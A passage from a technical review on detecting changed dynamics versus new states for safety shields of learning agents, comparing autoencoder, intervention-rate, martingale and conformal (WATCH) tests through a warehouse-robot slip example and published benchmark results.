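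4. During deployment, compute the five errors for each new transition, and raise the alarm only if all five reach the threshold.

For example, with M = 1,000 and δ = 0.95, the threshold is the 4,750th smallest of 5,000 errors. Requiring all five errors to reach this threshold reduces false alarms, because a single autoencoder may have learned some ordinary transition badly.

Prashant and colleagues also wanted to flag states whose outcomes are highly random, even if the training data covers them well. Their definition therefore compares the observed next state with the expected one, or with the most frequent one if the states are categories that can't be averaged. Taken literally, this definition would count every slip by the robot in the aisle as unusual, because the most frequent outcome is no slip. But the model correctly predicts that 2% of aisle crossings end in a slip, so a single slip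 is hardly evidence of mismatch, though a slip rate above 2% would be.

The autoencoders receive the current state but not the action. This matters little with a fixed policy, because the state then determines the action. But if the agent is still learning, the errors may rise even though the transition law is the same. Suppose the robot used to creep at the entrance to the shortcut and now crosses fast. The same starting state then leads to different next states. Engineers would have to retrain the autoencoders after each policy update or add the action as an input.

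### How well it worked

The researchers tested the detector on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), walking on four legs (Ant), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). Of the 2,000 test episodes for each task, 1,000 used the same environment as in training, 500 added random disturbances to the agent's actions, and 500 gave random new values to physical parameters such as gravity or mass. To test detection of unfamiliar states, the researchers compared rarely visited, unpredictable states with common, predictable ones in the unchanged environment.

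They measured each detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. UBOOD, one of the detectors they used for comparison, measures how uncertain the agent is about its future reward.

| Task | Autoencoders: unfamiliar states | Autoencoders: changed parameters | UBOOD: unfamiliar states | UBOOD: changed parameters |
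|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.850 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.823 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.755 | 0.669 |

UBOOD detected unfamiliar states about as well as the autoencoders on every task except Ant, but it was worse at detecting changed parameters on every task. The changed parameter on Ant was the scale of the joint torque, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. UBOOD's AUC for detecting this change was 0.376, well below chance, so it was usually more confident in the changed environment than in the original one.

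Uncertainty about future reward has the same weakness as an interval shield, because the agent keeps all its past experience when the environment changes. These results support basing the alarm on outcomes rather than on uncertainty alone.

Still, the autoencoders were unreliable. Their AUC on Pendulum was only about 0.70, even though the parameter changes were often extreme, with the pendulum's mass varying from a tenth to ten times its original value. For disturbed actions, DEXTER, a detector that looks for unusual patterns over time in the agent's observations, had a higher AUC than the autoencoders on three of the four tasks.

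### What calibration can guarantee

Prashant and colleagues claim that their threshold guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that at least this share of abnormal transitions will raise the alarm. The calibration doesn't support this claim, because all the recorded errors come from the unchanged environment and so only show how large errors are when nothing has changed.

With δ = 0.05, a single autoencoder's threshold is higher than only 5% of ordinary errors. If abnormal transitions tend to have errors at least as large as ordinary ones, at least 95% of them will reach the threshold. But this is an assumption about every possible change, and the calibration can't test it. The threshold is also low enough that 95% of ordinary transitions reach it.

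Requiring all five autoencoders to agree reduces false alarms only a little. Each autoencoder's error falls below the threshold on an average of 5% of ordinary transitions, so at most 25% of these transitions have at least one error below it. The other 75% or more would raise the alarm. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to many false alarms. With δ = 0.95, at most 5% of ordinary transitions would raise the alarm, but the guaranteed detection rate would also be only 5%.

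Calibration can support only the limit on false alarms, and this limit requires the calibration transitions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Successive steps of a run depend on each other, so exchangeability holds only approximately even with a fixed policy, and it can fail badly if the policy changes. In case one, many more crossings come from the poorly recorded shortcut, where errors are likely to be larger, so the alarm may go off more often than its calibration allows. Weighted conformal martingales, which are used to test for changed dynamics separately, are designed to correct for this kind of shift.

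No calibration can limit missed detections for every possible change, because some changes are too small to detect reliably. Suppose the aisle's slip rate rises from 0.020 to 0.021. Over 100 crossings, the chance of a slip-based alarm going off can then rise by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off by mistake would therefore have at most a 15% chance of detecting the change.

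Engineers can guarantee a detection rate if they specify the smallest change they need to detect, but they can't guarantee one for every change, however small. If the overall slip rate is 0.104 or higher, the alarm that requires 7 slips in 100 crossings goes off in at least about 91% of blocks.

### Alarms based on paths

An alarm can also compare whole episodes, without a model of individual transitions. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, write each episode as a sequence of visited states and measure its distance from a reference sequence. One such measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

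They tested ten such measures in a five-by-five maze where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They kept the policy fixed, added random noise to the transition probabilities, and compared 1,000 episodes from before and after each change. Across four noise levels and two policies, three of the measures detected all eight changes, while the weakest detected five. None raised a false alarm on two sets of episodes from the same maze.

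However, the distance did not always increase with the size of the change. With one policy, the agent's average edit distance from the best path was 2.65 before any change, 2.19 at the second noise level and 3.05 at the third.

A second experiment used CartPole with different values of gravity and pole length. Lee and Shim trained a new policy for each value, so differences between the episodes could come from the change in policy or the change in dynamics.

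Suppose the robot's log records each crossing as A for aisle or S for shortcut, and the reference is ten A's in a row. The expected edit distance is the expected number of S's, which is 0.04 before the change and 3 in case one. An alarm based on this distance would go off even if the shortcut were dry. In case two the robot takes the same routes as before, so the distance doesn't change and the alarm doesn't go off, although the aisle's slip rate has risen tenfold. Adding slips to the log would let the alarm detect the effect of the polish, but a harmless change of route would still trigger it.

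### Alarms based on the shield's interventions

Another simple signal is how often the shield overrides the agent, which most systems could easily record. Haroon and colleagues measured this on the pendulum, on CartPole and on a simulated four-rotor drone. The table shows the share of steps on which the backup controller took over.

| Mass compared with the original | Pendulum | CartPole | Drone |
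|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 30.48% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| 1.3 times | 4.99% | 0.81% | 0.14% |

The pendulum's shield uses the actual angle at each decision. A lighter pendulum swings faster than the model predicts, so it comes close to the limit more often and the shield intervenes more. The average doesn't show how much the episodes differed. Those that started near upright went well, but those that started at larger angles needed persistent intervention.

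The drone's intervention rate barely changed. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to its wider safety margin of 9 degrees, compared with 1.9 degrees for the pendulum. This could be an advantage, because an alarm based on interventions would not go off for a change that doesn't bring the system closer to danger.

But the intervention rate also depends on the policy. Training the pendulum agent on a range of masses reduced the rate at 0.7 times the original mass from 30.48% to zero. Several other policies, trained on the unchanged pendulum with a different learning algorithm, had intervention rates from zero to about 80%. Their rewards differed in how strongly they favoured long waits between decisions. A new policy can therefore raise the rate by more than the lighter pendulum did.

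For the warehouse robot, an alarm based on the intervention rate could be misleading, because it would go off when the shield was working and not when it was failing. The point-estimate shield permits fast crossings on both routes, so it never intervenes in either case, however often the robot slips. The interval shield blocks fast crossings of the shortcut. If the policy keeps attempting them 30% of the time, the intervention rate is 30%, even though the shield is preventing the danger. In case two, the interval shield doesn't intervene in the aisle until new data push its upper bound past 0.10.

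The pendulum's shield avoids part of this problem because it can measure danger directly from the angle, whereas the warehouse robot has no comparable warning before it slips.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A prediction error can only be measured after the transition, so if that transition is the accident, the alarm comes too late to prevent it. Uncertainty about future reward can sometimes give an earlier warning, because an unfamiliar state ahead also makes the value of the states leading to it uncertain.

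*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of whether an alarm and a fallback could prevent accidents. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five changes, such as a heavier box or one that started near the edge of the table. They counted it as an accident if the arm dropped the box onto the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 centimetres.

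All three detectors did well by the usual measure, each with an average AUC of about 0.90 for distinguishing changed episodes from normal ones. The researchers then set each alarm threshold so that 99% of normal validation data would not trigger it. For each accident, they replayed the episode to find the last moment when freezing the arm would have prevented it. The table shows how often two of the detectors raised the alarm by then. One measures the distance to the nearest recorded state. The other, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action and measures the prediction error.

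| Change | Accidents | Preventable by freezing | Timely alarm, nearest state | Timely alarm, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 83% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 10% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18% | 29% |

Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors raised an alarm in time for 52% to 65% of accidents. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of episodes that didn't need one. In many of these episodes, the detectors were right that something had changed, but the change was harmless. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are too sensitive and do not show whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous.

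The fallback, freezing the arm, was a separate limitation. It could have prevented 151 of the 198 accidents, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box. With a better fallback, the same alarms might have prevented more accidents.

The best detector also depended on the change. PEDM was much better with the heavier box, which looks normal until the arm lifts it. The nearest-state detector was better when the box started near the edge of the table, where the physics is the same but the states are unfamiliar. That is close to a covariate shift, although it comes from the starting position rather than a change in policy. A single alarm could combine both detectors, but it would include the false alarms of both.

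### What the benchmarks leave out

In the benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine artificial faults in LunarLander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of one fixed policy, then ran 20 episodes with each fault, starting the fault a third of the way through each episode.

PEDM had the highest average AUC, at 0.874. Most of the sensor faults were easy to detect, and for several of them the best detector was nearly perfect. The hardest fault to detect, with a best AUC of 0.636, changed the spacecraft's motion only when it fired its main engine. Of the nine, this fault is the most like the polished aisle, where the law changes for only one action in one place.

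A detector can have a high AUC and still raise the alarm late. When Mittag and colleagues scaled up the spacecraft's motion at every step, PEDM had an AUC of 0.927 but took an average of 297 steps to raise the alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest error in the normal validation data, and few abnormal errors exceeded it. A detector based on patterns over time had a slightly lower AUC, 0.899, but took 27 steps. A shield that relies on an alarm would probably do better with the second detector, if its false alarms were tolerable.

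The researchers also checked whether the detectors reacted to the normal course of an episode by labelling the later part of fault-free runs as abnormal. Six of the eight detectors gave the later steps higher scores, with AUCs between about 0.64 and 0.81, so they were partly responding to where the spacecraft was in its landing. The researchers corrected for this in the main results by comparing faulty and normal runs at the same time step, but a deployed alarm has no matching normal run to use.

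A policy that keeps improving could cause the same problem on a larger scale, but none of these experiments tests for it, because Prashant and colleagues, Haider and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues all keep the policy fixed. Mittag and colleagues' review of earlier benchmarks describes changes to physical parameters, dynamics and observations, but no policy that improves while the dynamics stay the same. The false-alarm rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of the rates for an agent that is still learning. To measure those rates, researchers could save an agent's policy at several stages of training, run each version in the same environment, and count how often the alarm goes off.

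## The case for testing new states and changed dynamics separately

A robot that is still learning keeps changing its routes, and each change could set off an alarm that responds to any mismatch. Two separate tests can help distinguish these changes from changes in the dynamics. An input test checks whether the agent meets each state-action pair about as often as before, and an outcome test checks whether the same pairs still lead to the same next states. The tests correspond, in that order, to the two factors in d(s,a) × P(s'|s,a), so a covariate shift should trigger only the input test. A dynamics change should trigger the outcome test, and may also trigger the input test if it alters where the agent goes.

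### An outcome test for each pair

In a finite model, the outcome test does not need to account for the policy. An MDP with fixed transition probabilities can be simulated by giving each state-action pair a deck of cards, where each card shows a next state drawn independently from P(s'|s,a). Whenever the agent meets a pair, it turns over the next card in that pair's deck and moves to the state shown. This reproduces the MDP exactly because the distribution of the next state depends only on the current pair. The policy determines which deck the agent uses and when, but it does not affect the cards still face down. The outcomes of successive visits to a pair are therefore independent draws from the same distribution under any policy, and a covariate shift only changes how quickly the agent works through each deck.

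The policy can still determine when the agent stops using a deck, which biases simple statistics. If a robot abandons the shortcut after its first slip, for example, its record always ends with a slip. At a true slip rate of 0.30, the slip rate within each such record averages about 0.52.

A test martingale avoids this problem. It is a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the tested hypothesis is true, the total's expected value after the next observation equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. This bound holds over the whole deck, so it holds no matter how many cards the agent turns over.

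In case two, the hypothesis is that the aisle's slip rate is still 0.02, and the alternative is that it is 0.20. For each outcome, a likelihood-ratio test multiplies the total by that outcome's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the hypothesis. A slip multiplies the total by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and a clean crossing by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816. Under the hypothesis, the expected factor is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1, as a test martingale requires. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.1%.

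After the polish, the logarithm of the total grows at an average rate per crossing of

0.20 × ln 10 + 0.80 × ln 0.816 ≈ 0.298.

The total has to reach a threshold of ln 1000, about 6.91, which takes about 6.91/0.298 ≈ 23 aisle crossings. The true average is about 26, because the last slip usually carries the total past the threshold. Four slips in 15 crossings are enough, or five in 27. The interval shield needed about 605 crossings to correct its estimate.

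The input test can work in the same way. In case one, the shortcut's share of crossings rises from 0.004 to 0.30, so each shortcut crossing multiplies the total by 75 and each aisle crossing multiplies it by about 0.70. Two shortcut crossings among the first six are enough to trigger an alarm. On average, the alarm goes off after about eight crossings and fewer than one slip, whereas the alarm that counts slips goes off only after seven slips. This earlier warning is a strong argument for a separate input test.

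*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) uses the same likelihood ratio to detect a change in the transition law. The policy's action probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel. The detection delay still depends on the policy, because an agent that rarely meets the changed state-action pair learns little about it. If the robot took the shortcut on 30% of its crossings, it would need about 33 crossings to go through the aisle 23 times.

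### What the 23 crossings leave out

The calculation assumes that the total is 1 when someone polishes the floor. But clean crossings before then lower the total's logarithm by an average of 0.153 each. If the test had already run for 100 crossings, it would need about 51 more to bring the total back to 1.

CUSUM, one of the methods that Banerjee and colleagues discuss, in effect restarts the total whenever it falls below 1. This limits the average rate of false alarms, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial stake among many possible starting times. If the change comes after t₀ observations, this lowers the logarithm of the total by about ln t₀. For a polish after 1,000 crossings, it would add about 23 crossings to the delay. They prove that the delay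 of any method with this guarantee must grow at least in proportion to ln t₀.

Engineers also won't know the new slip rate in advance. The mixture likelihood ratio in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) averages the evidence over many possible transition laws. If the robot's test gave equal weight to every slip rate from 0 to 1, five slips in 25 crossings would bring the total to 339, compared with 1,727 for a test designed for a slip rate of 0.20. Six slips in 30 crossings would push it past 1,000, so the averaged test needs only slightly more data.

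Testing many pairs requires more crossings. With 1,000 pairs, the threshold for each has to rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 0.1%. This doubles the number of crossings needed from 23 to 46.

The hardest problem is that the original slip rate is an estimate. For the aisle, 2,000 crossings make 0.02 a good approximation. For the shortcut, the estimate is 0, so the first slip would make the likelihood ratio infinite. The test would then report a dynamics change in case one, although the floor has not changed. To avoid this, the outcome test has to compare new outcomes with the recorded outcomes rather than the estimated rate, because the rate leaves out how few crossings were recorded.

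*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) develops such a test for labelled data, for example images of handwritten digits. The test ranks how strange each image is compared only with earlier images of the same digit. The ranks stay valid even if the labels follow a pattern, as when "q" is almost always followed by "u" in English text. In a shield, the state-action pair replaces the label and the next state replaces the image. After eight clean shortcut crossings, a slip on the ninth is the strangest outcome so far. If the slip was equally likely to fall on any of the nine crossings, it would come last with probability 1/9, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

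Vovk ran the method on 9,298 scanned digits. A test for changes in how each digit looks multiplied its initial stake by about 10¹⁰, and a test for changes in how often each digit appears multiplied its own by more than 10¹⁸. Vovk also proves that multiplying two such totals gives a valid test of whether anything has changed, so the evidence of change divides exactly into two parts.

A trajectory does not quite satisfy Vovk's assumptions, because each outcome is also the agent's next state and so affects which pair comes next. The argument with the decks still holds for each pair separately, so a shield can use the method if it gives every pair its own total and threshold.

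### Conformal p-values and betting

With continuous data, the same state-action pair hardly ever recurs, so its outcomes can't be compared directly. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe two tests for such data in *WATCH*. They designed the method to monitor prediction models, where the input might be a patient's record and the output a medical cost. For a shield, the input would be the state-action pair and the output the next state.

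The outcome test starts with a score for how strange each observation is, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual output. It turns the new score into a conformal p-value by ranking it among n recorded scores:

p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

The count of equal scores includes the new score itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If four of 99 recorded scores are larger than the new one and none is equal, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. When old and new observations are exchangeable, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If each new observation is added to the records after its p-value is computed, successive p-values are also independent.

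The test accumulates evidence by betting against this. For each observation, it multiplies its total by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where it chooses ε to be −1, 0 or 1 before it sees p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the total by 1.46, while a p-value of 0.96 multiplies it by 0.54. The average factor is 1 if p is uniform, so the total is a test martingale, and it has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c without a change.

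WATCH spreads its stake over the three values of ε and shifts it towards those that have done well. It also spreads some of the stake evenly at every step, so the total never falls below 0.2. This limits how much the test can lose before a late change. Since no bet can multiply the total by more than 1.5, an alarm at c = 100 takes at least 12 observations.

### Density-ratio weights and the diagnosis

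Under covariate shift, ordinary conformal p-values are no longer uniform, because the new inputs come from a different distribution than the recorded ones. WATCH corrects for this by weighting each record and the new observation in proportion to the density ratio g(x)/f(x), where f is the old input density and g is the new one, and scaling the weights to sum to 1. The p-value is then the total weight of scores larger than the new observation's score, plus u times the total weight of scores equal to that score, where u is drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

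In case one, weighting each of the eight recorded shortcut crossings by the ratio of 75 brings them to 30% of the records' total weight, which matches the shortcut's share of new crossings.

WATCH uses a separate input test to determine when to start using the weights. This test scores each input by its distance from its nearest neighbour and bets on the resulting p-values. Until the running total from these bets passes a chosen threshold, the outcome test gives every record the same weight. WATCH then freezes the set of records, trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and estimates the density ratio from the classifier's probabilities. From then on, the outcome test jointly checks that the same inputs still lead to the same outputs and that the estimated weights are correct.

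| Input test | Outcome test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights can correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift (for a shield, a dynamics change) |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift, which the weights cannot correct |

In case two, only the outcome test should raise an alarm, which gives the correct diagnosis. In case one, the input test raises an alarm, and the outcome test may eventually raise one too, because the eight recorded shortcut crossings by chance contain no slips and their large weights give them a lot of influence. If the score is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise, about 14% of the p-values will be below 0.05, rather than the expected 5%. When both tests raise an alarm, the diagnosis is extreme covariate shift, which is also correct.

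*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a similar pair of conformal tests. The first compares each data point with all the others, and the second compares it only with points that have the same label.

### How well WATCH worked

Prinster and colleagues first tested whether the weights prevent unnecessary alarms. They trained a neural network on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey and monitored it on 3,000 new observations. After the 500th, they selected mostly younger and better-educated people, whose outcomes are easier to predict. They repeated the test with 200 random seeds.

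The network's prediction intervals were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After the shift, the unweighted intervals contained it more often than that, but the unweighted conformal test still raised an alarm. The weighted version made the intervals narrower, kept their coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm. These results are averages over the 200 runs.

A separate experiment measured how quickly the tests detect a concept shift that starts 100 observations after deployment. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provided a comparison test, which tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the right answer. All the tests had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table shows the average number of observations between the shift and the alarm.

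| Dataset | WATCH | Unweighted conformal test | Loss-tracking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the loss-tracking test, but the unweighted conformal test was just as fast as WATCH, so the weights do not explain the difference. WATCH's advantage over loss tracking also shrank with versions of the tests that allow one false alarm every 20,000 observations on average. On the medical data, WATCH then took 102.1 observations and loss tracking took 111.3. On the bike-sharing data, loss tracking was slightly faster.

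The accuracy of the weights depends on the classifier used to compute them. In one simulation, logistic regression could not distinguish the old inputs from the new ones because no straight line separated them, and the outcome test raised an alarm. With a neural-network classifier, the test raised no alarm for the same shift. For a shield, a poor classifier could therefore trigger an outcome alarm even though the dynamics had not changed.

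To test the diagnosis, Prinster and colleagues simulated a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift on the medical data. The average totals over 200 runs followed the expected pattern in all three simulations, but averages do not show how often a single run would lead to the right diagnosis. None of the simulations combined a covariate shift with a concept shift.

### Why trajectories are harder

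WATCH's experiments use separate examples, such as survey respondents or images, rather than the connected steps of a trajectory. A robot's data are in one way better suited to an outcome test, because the next state arrives one step after the action, whereas Liu and colleagues point out that the labels a prediction model needs often arrive late or not at all.

The main difficulty is that WATCH's limit on false alarms requires independent p-values. The first four versions of the paper claimed that correct weights always make the p-values independent. The researchers found a gap in this claim while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and the fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency. Bag sufficiency means that once the unordered collection, or "bag", of past observations is known, their order gives no further information about the next one.

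Prinster and colleagues show why the condition matters with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is a fair coin toss too, but if they differ, the third repeats the second. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the third tends to be low when the second is below 0.5. Someone who bets on a low third p-value in these cases will gain 8.3% on average even though the data follow the hypothesis exactly, so a total built from such bets does not limit false alarms.

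A trajectory generally violates bag sufficiency. If the robot has just crossed from hall A to hall B, its next crossing starts in hall B, but the bag of past crossings does not show which one came last. A policy that learns can also violate the condition, for example by avoiding a route after a recent slip. WATCH's covariate-shift setting satisfies the condition because its observations are independent, so the correction does not change the paper's experimental results.

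One way to make the transitions independent is to keep the policy fixed, restart the robot independently for each episode, and use only one randomly chosen transition per episode. But if an episode lasts 50 steps, this discards 98% of the data, and the test takes about 50 times as many steps to detect a change.

Another fix is to replace the bag with a summary that suits trajectories. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains how conformal methods can use other summaries of past data, and *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) notes that conformal testing also works for Markov models. In a finite model, the summary could count how often each pair led to each next state. In a continuous model, engineers would first have to divide the space into regions. Vovk notes that the label-based test works with any feature that takes finitely many values, so the region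 could serve as that feature.

The regions must be small enough for the transition law to be nearly constant inside each one. If a region contained both of the robot's routes, case one would raise the region's slip rate from 0.021 to 0.104, and the outcome test would flag a covariate shift as a dynamics change. Smaller regions reduce this risk, but each has fewer records, and running more tests requires higher thresholds.

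A shield with a probabilistic model can use a third test. For a single measurement, such as the distance the robot slides, it computes the probability that the model gave to a value no larger than the observed one. If the model is correct, these probabilities are uniform and independent along any trajectory, under any policy. If the model is wrong in a region with little data, they will depart from this pattern as soon as the policy goes there. The test then detects a mismatch without showing whether new states or changed dynamics caused it, so engineers can use it to diagnose a dynamics change only where the records are plentiful.

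In continuous spaces, all these methods need some assumption. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, study tests that compare two samples' outcomes at the same inputs. They prove that if the inputs are continuous and a test limits false alarms for every possible law relating inputs to outcomes, it can't detect any change at a rate above that limit. No exact input occurs twice, so a law that varies sharply between neighbouring inputs could always explain a difference between the samples. Assuming that the law varies smoothly makes the problem solvable, but that assumption could fail at the edge of a wet patch on the floor, where friction changes abruptly.

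### The cost of a fixed set of records

WATCH has another source of dependence, even when the observations are independent, because once it freezes its records, it compares every new observation with the same set. In case one, the eight lucky shortcut crossings would make each new slip look surprising, so the test would count the same luck many times. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing new records for every test, which takes much more data, or using enough records that luck has little effect.

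Letting the records grow creates the opposite problem, because observations from after a change join the records and make later ones look normal. In simulations of changing class frequencies, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* found that conformal tests failed to detect a harmful shift present from the first observation, because all their data came from the changed distribution.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the records fixed and correct for the dependence exactly. With n records, a new observation can have any of n + 1 ranks. If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new observation has rank j is

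(1 + number of earlier new observations with rank j) / (n + t).

With eight records, the first new observation ranks above all of them with probability 1/9. If it does, the second also ranks above all eight with probability 2/10, because the first result suggests that the records happened to be low. The test bets against these probabilities instead of uniform ones, so it does not count records that happened to be low as new evidence of change each time an observation exceeds them.

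The method needs independent observations and does not use density-ratio weights, so it can't directly replace WATCH's weighted test. It would work for the outcomes of a single pair, because each deck consists of independent draws.

A small set of records still limits what any such test can detect. Kuang and Xia prove this for a normally distributed measurement whose mean changes. If the mean shifts by half a standard deviation and false alarms are limited to 5%, their formula gives at most a 41% chance of detection with eight records, however long the monitoring lasts. For the shortcut, a separate outcome test would avoid many false diagnoses but could miss a real change.

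### How a learning policy can hide a polished floor

WATCH's diagnosis rule has a more serious problem when the agent keeps learning. Suppose the robot first shifts 30% of its crossings to the shortcut, as in case one, and the input test raises an alarm. Someone then polishes the aisle, as in case two. The outcome test raises an alarm too, and the rule classifies the change as an extreme covariate shift. If the engineers respond by closing the shortcut, the robot will make all its crossings in the aisle, where it now slips 20% of the time.

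The rule treats two alarms as covariate shift alone, although the dynamics may have changed too. A policy that keeps improving will keep triggering the input test, so the rule may never report a dynamics change. The simplest fix is to treat two alarms as covariate shift with a possible dynamics change. This avoids the wrong diagnosis, but the tests then can't identify the cause when both trigger, which is the situation a learning agent produces most often.

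Engineers could also update the policy in batches. After each update, they would collect new reference data with the policy held fixed and restart both tests. The input test should then raise no alarm until the next update, and an alarm from the outcome test alone would again indicate a dynamics change. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly alternates between testing and learning. After each new batch of data, it tests for a change, updates the policy using only the data since the latest change, and collects the next batch with the new policy.

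Batches slow down learning, and each restart is another chance for a false alarm. With a 0.1% limit per test, ten restarts could bring a test's overall chance of a false alarm close to 1%. If someone polishes the floor while the robot is collecting reference data, the new reference will also include the slippery floor. To prevent this, engineers could keep the older outcome records for each state-action pair, which remain valid after a policy update.

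Separate outcome tests for each pair or region solve the masking problem most directly. The aisle test compares aisle crossings only with earlier aisle crossings, so its result doesn't depend on how many robots use the shortcut or whether the input test has raised an alarm. This works because the robot had crossed the aisle 2,000 times before the change. A pair it had never visited would have no earlier outcomes to compare.

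## When observed transitions can and cannot tell the two apart

Separate tests are useful only if the data can show which kind of change has happened. That depends on how often the agent visited a state-action pair before the change and on the shield's definition of a state.

### How much the earlier visits can settle

Suppose the robot slips on 30% of its fast crossings of some route, and has now crossed it often enough for engineers to be sure of that rate. There are two possible explanations. Either the slip rate was always 0.30, or it used to be 0.02 and rose to 0.30 before the new crossings began. The new crossings have the same probability under both explanations, so they cancel out of the comparison and only the earlier ones count. With n earlier crossings and k slips, the likelihood ratio in favour of a change is

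(0.02^k × 0.98^(n−k)) / (0.30^k × 0.70^(n−k)).

The table gives this ratio for several possible records. For the aisle, the later rate is 0.20 instead of 0.30.

| Earlier record | Crossings | Slips | Likelihood ratio for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route the robot had never crossed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The shortcut | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| The shortcut, if one crossing had ended in a slip | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
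| The shortcut, with a longer clean record | 21 | 0 | 1,170 |
| The aisle | 2,000 | 40 | about e³⁰⁶ |

For a route with no earlier crossings, the ratio stays at 1 even after a million new ones. The robot can learn how slippery the route is now, but not whether it used to be safer. This limit applies only to changes before the robot started using the route. If the floor gets worse later, the crossings up to that point are the earlier record.

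The eight clean crossings of the shortcut favour a change by about 15 to 1, which is misleading because the shortcut has always been dangerous. Even if the engineers chose the earlier slip rate that best fits a change, which is zero, the ratio would rise only to 17 to 1. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely they thought a change was beforehand. The evidence would raise a a prior probability of 1% to about 13%, and one of 50% to 94%.

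Misleading evidence this strong is uncommon, but the point-estimate shield selects for it. The dangerous shortcuts it leaves open are those where, by chance, few slips were recorded, so later slips there surprise the engineers. In the aisle, by contrast, a ratio of e³⁰⁶ would outweigh any reasonable prior belief.

Detection methods that don't assume a known starting law have the same limit. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, study agents that repeatedly choose among options whose average rewards can jump. Their guarantee of timely detection requires the number of observations before the change, m, to be greater than

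m₀ = 8σ²β / Δ².

Here Δ is the size of the change in the average, σ² limits how widely the outcomes spread (1/4 is enough for any outcome between 0 and 1), and β grows with the logarithm of the length of the run and of the strictness of the false-alarm limit. Except in unusual settings, their limit on the delay, d, then satisfies

1/d = 1/m₀ − 1/m.

If the number of earlier observations, m, is twice the minimum, m₀, the delay is at most 2m₀. As m falls towards m₀, the upper bound on the delay goes to infinity, so waiting longer cannot make up for having too few earlier observations.

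For a run of 10,000 crossings and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, β is about 80. The guarantee would then require about 2,050 earlier crossings of the shortcut, which has eight, and about 4,950 of the aisle, which has 2,000. The aisle falls short because the formula does not account for how rare slips are. Huang and Veeravalli's simulations show that their bound is loose. In the same simulations, not knowing the law before the change added more delay than not knowing the law after it, even with at least 4,000 earlier observations.

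Larger changes can be detected from shorter records. *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* (2021) simulated a change that gives at least five times as much evidence per observation as the polish, and varied the number of earlier observations. With 250 earlier observations, every method's detection delay was within a constant of the best possible detector's.

### Dividing a rise in slips between the two causes

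Engineers may also want to know how much of a rise in slips comes from each cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method for this kind of question in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. In one of their examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The drop might occur because the two states have different kinds of people, or because similar people have different chances of having a job.

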